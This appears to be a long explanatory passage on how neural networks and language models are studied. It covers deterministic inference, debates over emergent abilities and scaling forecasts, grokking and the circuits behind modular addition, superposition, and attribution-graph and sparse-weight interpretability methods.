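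The other remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The rounding errors remain, but they are the same every time. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman that Thinking Machines Lab generated were identical. But in a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the improved version of the fixed-order routines, compared with 26 seconds normally.

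LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, a program for running language models. Its tests produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal operation, but every test produced only one in deterministic mode.

Exact agreement can also help training. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and one program often generates the answers while another updates the weights. Because of rounding differences, the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. When the probabilities matched bit for bit, training ran smoothly with no correction.

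### Repeatable but still opaque

These methods let us test directly whether randomness makes networks opaque. If we fix every seed and the order of every addition, then train a network and run it at temperature zero, it will have the same weights and give the same answers every time. Kwok and colleagues' unaltered copies and Jordan's fixed-seed runs were already repeatable in this way during training.

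Such a network is no easier to explain. Its weights could have come from ordinary training, so someone who wants to know why it mistakes a cat for a dog still has to work through the same list of multiplications. Prediction opacity therefore doesn't depend on randomness. Randomness alone doesn't make a system opaque either, since a short formula describes how a stochastic threshold unit behaves.

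Noise does make some questions harder, particularly questions about training. Suppose two of Summers and Dinneen's networks differ by one starting bit, and only one of them recognises a certain picture. The bit caused the difference in the sense that nothing else was different. But training took nearly 49,000 steps, and nobody knows a shorter account of how the bit led to the mistake than the steps themselves. There may be no more interesting reason why one network succeeded and the other failed. This is a clear case of learning opacity, and it remains even when the whole process is repeatable.

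Variation between runs also limits what researchers can learn from a single network. A network trained from another seed might not rely on the same features, so researchers need to examine several networks before they draw conclusions about the training method. The variation is useful for this comparison, because whatever all the networks share is unlikely to be an accident of the seed.

Someone using a model through a company's server can most simply investigate an answer by changing one word of the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. On an ordinary server, the answer might change anyway, because a different batch can change the order in which numbers are added. The user therefore has to send each version many times. If the server always adds in the same order, sending each version once at temperature zero is enough to show whether the word made a difference, but not why.

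## Measurements of sudden new abilities as models grow

Developers usually train a series of small models before they pay for a large one, hoping to predict what the large one will be able to do. This works well for a language model's loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as the model, its training data and the amount of computation grow together. Individual abilities often don't follow such a curve.

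### From 8 to 80 per cent

The best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 in several sizes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Guessing would give a score of 25 per cent. All the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 per cent.

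The loss can fall smoothly even when ability at one task jumps, because that task makes up a tiny part of the text that the loss averages over. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day's weather.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of these cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. Complexity scientists use the word more strictly, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, deny that a jump in ability is enough to count as emergence. One of Wei and colleagues' cases is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. No version of GPT-3 beat chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suggested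 that the model's design might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters.

Curves of this kind plot the test scores of a few finished models. They don't isolate the effect of size, because larger models usually also get more computation, and models from different companies differ in data and design. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion), did not. Better data may be the reason, but Wei and colleagues note that testing every difference between the models would cost too much. The size at which an ability appears can also change as methods improve. Training on written instructions at first helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more, but other researchers soon got it to work with 11 billion.

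The curves also have few points. GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its results can't show how quickly accuracy at addition improved within that range. Each point usually comes from a single training run.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows:

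loss = (N/c)^α, with α below zero.

The probability of getting one token right is then e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly. But the usual rule for arithmetic gives a point only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, an answer of K tokens is entirely right with probability

(e^(−loss))ᴷ.

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
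|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column falls steadily, while the last stays near zero and then rises sharply. A test with few questions makes the rise look even more abrupt, because a model that gets 0.1 per cent of answers right will usually score zero on 100 questions, the same as a model that lacks the ability completely.

If we apply this to GPT-3's addition and treat each sum as four independent digits, 8 per cent accuracy means that each digit is right 53 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent accuracy means that each is right 95 per cent of the time. That is still a large improvement for a 13-fold increase in size, but the ability no longer appears from almost nothing.

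The usual scoring rule for multiple-choice tests is a threshold. A model gets 1 point if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49 to 51 per cent raises the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then open to the public, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the same outputs improved steadily with model size. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also deliberately created apparent jumps in a family of small image networks, whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, by giving a network credit only when it classified several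 handwritten digits correctly in a row.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. This is weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiment, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. A more direct check rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

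### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Sometimes an all-or-nothing score matters more than a smooth one. Someone who needs the total of an invoice can't use an answer with nine correct digits out of ten, so for that person the ability does appear late and then improve quickly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best scoring rule depends on what people want. They also limit their claim to some of the emergent abilities reported so far, and say that language models may have some that are truly emergent.

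Smooth scores are also of limited help with prediction. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose accuracy stayed near chance, but they couldn't tell from this at what size the accuracy would start to rise.

Some jumps remain under continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval, with the Brier score and the probability of the right answer, and plotted the results against each model's pre-training loss instead of its size. Under both scores, as under accuracy, performance began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain value. As Havlík notes, the paper redefines an emergent ability as one that models with a lower loss have and models with a higher loss lack. This removes some of the confusion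 between size, data and computation, since all three affect the loss. Researchers still can't predict the ability in advance, because they find the critical loss only after some model has passed it. The improvement may also be gradual once it begins.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a cleaner counterexample, an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. That limit doesn't depend on the choice of score. But the task was designed to need many layers, so the result shows that such abilities can exist but is little evidence of how many of the published jumps are of this kind.

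### Two hundred seeds for every model size

Both sides had mostly compared one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small transformers at each size, each from a different random seed. The main experiment used 200 seeds per size. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. They wrote each answer starting with the units digit, and markers in the input showed which digits belonged together. Each model was tested on 64,000 sums, so chance in the choice of sums explains very little of the difference between models.

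At many sizes, the models split into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly failed. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. In Jordan's experiments, by contrast, the ordinary accuracy of image networks barely depended on the seed.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models to count, with 250 seeds per size, and plotted accuracy against size for each seed. Of the two most extreme curves, one stayed low and then jumped, and the other rose almost in a straight line, although the data and settings were the same. Each curve is in effect a series of separate draws, one per size, because using the same seed at two sizes does not give the networks meaningfully related starting weights.

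An invented example shows how a gradual change can look like a jump. Suppose failed runs score 2 per cent and successful runs 90 per cent, and the chance of success rises evenly over five sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| 2 | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 46% | 90% |
| 4 | 70% | 64% | 90% |
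| 5 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

Someone who trains one model per size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump, at a size that depends on luck, and a 41 per cent chance of seeing the curve drop at least once. Only the average over many runs shows that nothing special happened between sizes 2 and 3. A smooth curve can appear when successive runs come from the same cluster and that cluster gradually improves.

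In the addition task, the most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score, the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. In the counting task, the average score fell over a range of widths before rising again. Fewer runs succeeded over that range, but the scores of those that did kept rising.

The addition models also had a real threshold, with the successful cluster appearing abruptly when they reached three layers or a certain small width, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. In the counting task, one-layer models of every width were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but all failed on longer ones. These results give some support to Wei and colleagues' idea of a minimum size, but a curve from single runs is likely to overestimate that size.

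Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had caused the clusters. They scored each test sum by its highest token loss, which changes continuously, and averaged these scores over the test. The two clusters remained. This measure is still quite similar to exact match, because one bad token dominates the score. Averaging the loss over all tokens would have been less like exact match, but it would also have hidden the rare errors that make a long sum wrong.

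### Eighty versions of one language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would be far too expensive. Zhao and colleagues therefore took Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the final scoring layer with random ones. They then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. For the model with half a billion parameters, they did this 80 times for each mixture:

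| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy on new MMLU questions |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most of the 80 models |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | Around 25% or more for all the models |

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy, so a model scoring near zero was not choosing an option properly. The clusters mainly separate models that had relearned the answer format from models that had not. Some models in the upper cluster also recovered part of their knowledge, but this is a much more modest ability than "emergent ability" suggests.

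The 10 per cent mixture also produced clusters in the models' loss on the MMLU questions. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. If the true distribution had one peak, a gap this large would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. The same models' ordinary training losses formed a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only training loss would not have known that some models had failed to learn the format.

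With the same 10 per cent mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 consistently reached at least 25 per cent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its size. But they trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for two, so the extra training may account for part of the difference.

A third experiment, with small models trained from scratch, shows that a larger model can also be more consistently wrong. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted two rules. For "The dog that can't swim can run", the correct rule moves the main verb's "can" to the front and gives "Can the dog that can't swim run?" The wrong rule moves the first auxiliary verb and gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" With one mixture of training sentences, models with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent because they followed neither rule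 consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero.

### Full training runs from different seeds

Replacing two parts of a finished model is a limited substitute for training it again. All 80 copies kept the same weights everywhere else and were relearning something the original model could already do, so we can't infer from the results how much 80 separately trained versions of Qwen2.5 would differ.

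Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used the Pythia language models, which have ten complete training runs with different random seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. Some runs of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the time varied from run to run.

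The probability that a model gave to the right number stayed very small for much of training and then rose abruptly between two saved versions, so this jump also appears when the score is continuous. Baherwani and colleagues traced it to changes in attention. When they copied the later version's attention patterns into the earlier version, it could do most of the task. Sudden learning during training differs from jumps between model sizes, but it helps to explain them. If each run learns a skill at a random moment, and larger models tend to learn it sooner, a larger share of the larger models will have learned it by the end of training.

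The main tests used a single prompt for each task, although the findings also held with several. GPT-3 is more than 400 times larger than the largest Pythia model in the study. Nobody has shown that GPT-3's jump in addition performance came from a lucky seed, but the two studies show that one training run per model size can't rule this out.

### Forecasting a large model from smaller ones

When test scores are hard to extrapolate, researchers can first predict the loss from the planned computation, then the score from the loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that only a minority of scaling laws for tasks extrapolate reliably, and that models with almost the same loss can differ substantially in what they can do. Further training after the main run also adds to these differences because it often brings out latent abilities, so models that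 used similar amounts of computation can perform very differently, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026).

The most striking recent success is a method that makes a test easier until small models can do some of it. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens. They call the amount of help H, with H = 0 for the original test. Apart from a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

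accuracy = sigmoid(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where C is the logarithm of the model's training computation or its number of parameters, and the βs are constants that they fit to the small models. Help and size can therefore stand in for each other. With invented values of 2, 8 and −46 for the constants, and computation counted in single arithmetic operations, the formula gives:

| Training computation | No help | H = 0.5 | H = 1 |
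|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.03% | 2% | 50% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2% | 12% | 88% |
| 10²³ | 50% | 98% | nearly 100% |

Without help, both small models would probably score at or near zero on a test with a few hundred questions, which leaves no trend to extend. The columns with help show that ten times more computation adds 2 to the number inside the sigmoid. Three more tenfold increases would raise the second model's number without help from −6 to 0, which is an accuracy of 50 per cent.

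The test used Delphi, a series of models built for studying scaling, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the method predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 per cent. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points, and still missed by 12 when the fit included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and three tests, including a mathematics competition and a very hard expert exam, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

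This is good evidence that at least some apparent jumps are predictable from much smaller models, but it doesn't yet show whether this holds for the largest ones. The biggest Delphi model used only about a third of the computation that went into GPT-3, and it was trained only once, so nobody knows how much its score depends on the seed. The main results also leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero without help. A developer can't know beforehand that the large model will fail too, so a useful method must also avoid predicting abilities that the large model won't have.

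Another way to extend the range of forecasts is to train small models directly on the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that a law based on this method can predict whether an ability will have appeared in models with up to four times as much computation. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks from models' earlier results. The network's average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard curve, and it also worked for families of models that were not in its training data. However, the forecast then comes from a network whose own behaviour is hard to predict.

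Researchers who know how an ability develops can forecast when it will appear in an individual training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random seeds, and tracked when each learned induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Induction depends on a simpler attention pattern that looks back at the previous token. Runs developed induction in almost exactly the same order as they had developed the simpler pattern, which typically appeared 975 steps earlier, or about 15 per cent of training. But in an artificial language where looking back was useful for another reason, the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs that Howe had prevented from learning induction. Adding a second condition, based on how induction works, removed the false alarms.

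All these forecasts concern abilities that someone has already named and can test. Hints also require a worked solution to each problem or a stronger model, and Howe's method requires knowledge of the mechanism. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts any text as input, so an entire area of competence can go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. Developers can use better scaling laws to estimate the next model's score on a mathematics test, but not to find abilities that nobody has written a test for.

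## Attempts to take trained networks apart

Howe could forecast induction because other researchers had already worked out how transformers do it. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers study a trained network's weights and activity to try to describe the method it uses. The field's most complete success is with a very small network that adds two numbers.

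### Memorising first, generalising much later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where the numbers from 0 to 96 wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

The network was nearly perfect on the training half of the table in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right. Power and colleagues named this late improvement grokking. Anyone checking the network at step 10,000 would reasonably have concluded that it had memorised its examples and would never do more.

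The delay before a network generalises depends strongly on the amount of data. For a table of permutations, when the training set covered 25 to 30 per cent of the entries, removing one per cent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other changes to training. For some tables, the networks never generalised within the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

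Whether a given run groks can also depend on rounding. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied networks with about 12,000 parameters. Changing the order of additions or the type of processor changed which seeds grokked, but had no detectable effect on the share that did. Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in image networks.

### How one network adds modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023) took apart a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, where 100 + 50 is 37 because 150 leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. The network had one layer, with four attention heads (separate copies of the attention step), 512 hidden units and roughly 227,000 parameters in total. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

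A clock face shows the basic idea. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because turning 300 degrees and then another 90 brings the hand to 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30. The network does something similar with 113 positions and several clocks that run at different speeds:

1. It turns each input into waves. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The weights that convert the input a into a list of numbers produce cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. They do the same for b.
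2. The attention step and the hidden units combine these into the waves for the sum, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up these values over all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

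The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs more than one because a single wave has several peaks of almost the same height. If all five count equally, the scores for a few possible answers are:

| Answer | Score from frequency 14 alone | Score from all five |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 1 | 0.71 | −1.97 |
| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| Wrong by 16 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

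Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes the right answer from one that is wrong by 8. Frequency 35 separates them easily, because its wave is near its lowest point at the wrong answer. The five waves peak together only at the right answer.

### How they checked it

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that nearly every part of the network was periodic. The input weights contained only six sizeable frequencies, and the later parts used five of them. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula in waves of a single frequency explained over 85 per cent of the unit's variation. The weights from the hidden units to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

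Such regularities could still be a side effect of some other method. The stronger evidence comes from replacing or removing parts of the network and measuring the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten patterns in the hidden units' activity | 0.00000012 |
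| Remove only those ten patterns | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network did worse than random guessing without the ten patterns. Removing everything except those patterns improved it. The formula therefore describes the useful part of the calculation, and most of what it leaves out makes the network slightly worse. Few explanations in this field have passed such a severe test, which was possible partly because the researchers could run the network on every possible input.

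### Gradual progress under a sudden jump

Once they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was present earlier in training, using two losses. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five are removed and everything else is kept. A network that had only memorised its examples would have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss.

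| Phase | Passes through the data | Changes in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall, while restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling, the weights shrink sharply and test loss suddenly drops |

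The network had built most of its general method before its test results improved at all. Nanda and colleagues attribute the transition to weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights during training. The wave method solves the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Once the method works, weight decay removes the memorised part, and the test results improve.

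Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Power and colleagues' million-step example of grokking used no weight decay, but it trained on random batches, and the noise from these can also favour some solutions over others. Weight decay is therefore probably not the only possible cause of grokking.

The same distinction matters for the jumps with model size in the previous section, since a score can jump while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. But nobody could have used these measures to predict this network's jump, because researchers learned which five frequencies to track by analysing the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come. The analysis also doesn't explain why training settled on those five frequencies rather than others. It removes much of this network's prediction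 opacity but only some of its learning opacity.

### The clock and the pizza

Soon afterwards, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found what looked like a different method for the same task. They named Nanda and colleagues' method the Clock, and found that networks with fixed, uniform attention did not seem to use it.

These networks also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 2 is at 60 degrees and 4 is at 120. Their midpoint is at 90 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 180, the position of 6. Zhong and colleagues called this method the Pizza because the midpoints for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only something like an absolute value, which ReLUs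 can easily compute.

With only one circle, the Pizza method cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8, although the answers are different. The numbers in each pair are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. As expected, the network's score for the right answer also depended on how far apart the inputs were. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores on each circle, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

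This appeared to show that two networks with the same data can learn different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They grouped all the units of one frequency, rather than studying units separately, and looked at the shape of their joint activity before the ReLU. In Zhong and colleagues' own Clock and Pizza networks, the activity formed a flat disc, as expected if the network adds the two points. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

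*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general description that covers all the reported variants. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves candidates 8 and 16 places from the right answer, which the other frequencies rule out. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed in networks of several designs.

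The finding that the network uses waves has held up well through this dispute. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that generates pictures of the answers. Researchers disagree about how the waves combine, and about how different two calculations must be to count as different algorithms. If researchers can revise their account of how the waves combine after more than two years, in the best-understood network in the field, explanations of larger networks need even more caution.

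*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that transformers learn two methods of sorting, only one of which works on longer lists. Testing a network only on short lists could easily fail to show which method it has learned.

### Superposition: three features in two numbers

In the addition network, most hidden units each respond to a single frequency. Units in language models are usually less specialized. One unit in Anthropic's small model, for example, was active for four unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input that it responds to) than it has units by spreading each feature across several units.

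A small example shows how this works. Suppose a layer has only two numbers but needs to represent three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

- A is (1, 0).
- B is (−0.5, 0.87).
- C is (−0.5, −0.87).

When several features are present, the layer adds their directions. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the two numbers by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU:

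| Features present | The two numbers | Readings for A, B and C before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is read correctly because the ReLU removes the negative readings. When two are active, they interfere with each other and both readings drop to half. When all three are active, the readings cancel to zero.

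The arrangement is worthwhile if the features rarely occur together. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 1 per cent of the cases where any is present. Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions typically interfere by only about 1 per cent, so a large layer can hold far more features than it has units, with little interference between any one pair.

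The first number in the example changes whenever any of the three features appears, so it has no single meaning when studied alone. The features can still be described simply and exactly as three directions, one for each feature. Researchers who suspect superposition therefore look for directions instead of studying units separately. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a long list of features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any one input. In the example, it would ideally replace the two numbers with three features, one for each direction.

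### Attribution graphs

Anthropic applied a related tool to a commercial language model in March 2025. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained a replacement for the model's perceptron layers, made of features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the activity at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

The replacement doesn't match the original model perfectly, so for each prompt researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effects between features add together. For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 3. If a "state" feature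 adds 1 and an error term subtracts 0.5, the total input to "Texas" is 3.5.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program keeps only the most influential ones. This typically removes about nine tenths of the features and leaves the graph explaining 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the result on the original model.

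In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step path, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

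Researchers examined how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break altered the last word, but changing them elsewhere did not. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they tried.

When adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku had some features that estimated the size of the answer and others that worked like a table of last digits, where a 6 and a 9 give an answer ending in 5. Together these gave 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a collection of rules of thumb. In a smaller language model with 18 layers, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition. Other researchers have used waves to describe addition in language models, much like those in Nanda and colleagues'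 network, and Ameisen and colleagues consider the two descriptions largely compatible.

### What attribution graphs leave out

The largest replacements still had substantial errors:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the replacement | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in rebuilding the perceptrons' output | 11.5% | 21.7% |

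Without the correction for each prompt, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of tests. The tests left out tokens that were easy for the original model to predict, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

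The method's largest gap is attention. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again, the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting part, which is that the model attended to "Sally" because that word had followed "Aunt". Older methods could explain this case.

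The method can also fail on unusual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues tried it on a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active for all twelve. Adding features reduces the error, but larger replacements tended to have narrower features, which can make the result harder to summarise. People then have to group features by hand, which takes judgement and loses detail.

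A replacement model can match the original's output without matching its mechanism. To compare the mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical. The differences grew over later layers. A graph is therefore a better guide to the next step of a calculation than to a long chain of steps, and Anthropic treats each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model.

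Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models. This makes it unlikely that the method works only for its inventors, but replication does not close the gap in coverage.

### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by changing how it trains the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced almost all of a small language model's weights to be zero. This left each unit with only a few connections, which makes it difficult to spread a feature over many units. They then removed every part of the model that a given task did not need.

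One task was to close a piece of quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has one unit that responds to any quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. A person can read the whole method from a handful of units and connections.

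These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. But they covered only a few simple tasks the researchers had designed, and each circuit matched the model only up to a chosen level of loss on its task. Sparser weights also made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The results show that some networks can be built to be easier to understand. They reveal less about the networks people use, although early experiments suggested the method might help explain those too.

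Work in 2026 includes Anthropic's translations of activations into English. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes VPD, which breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations.

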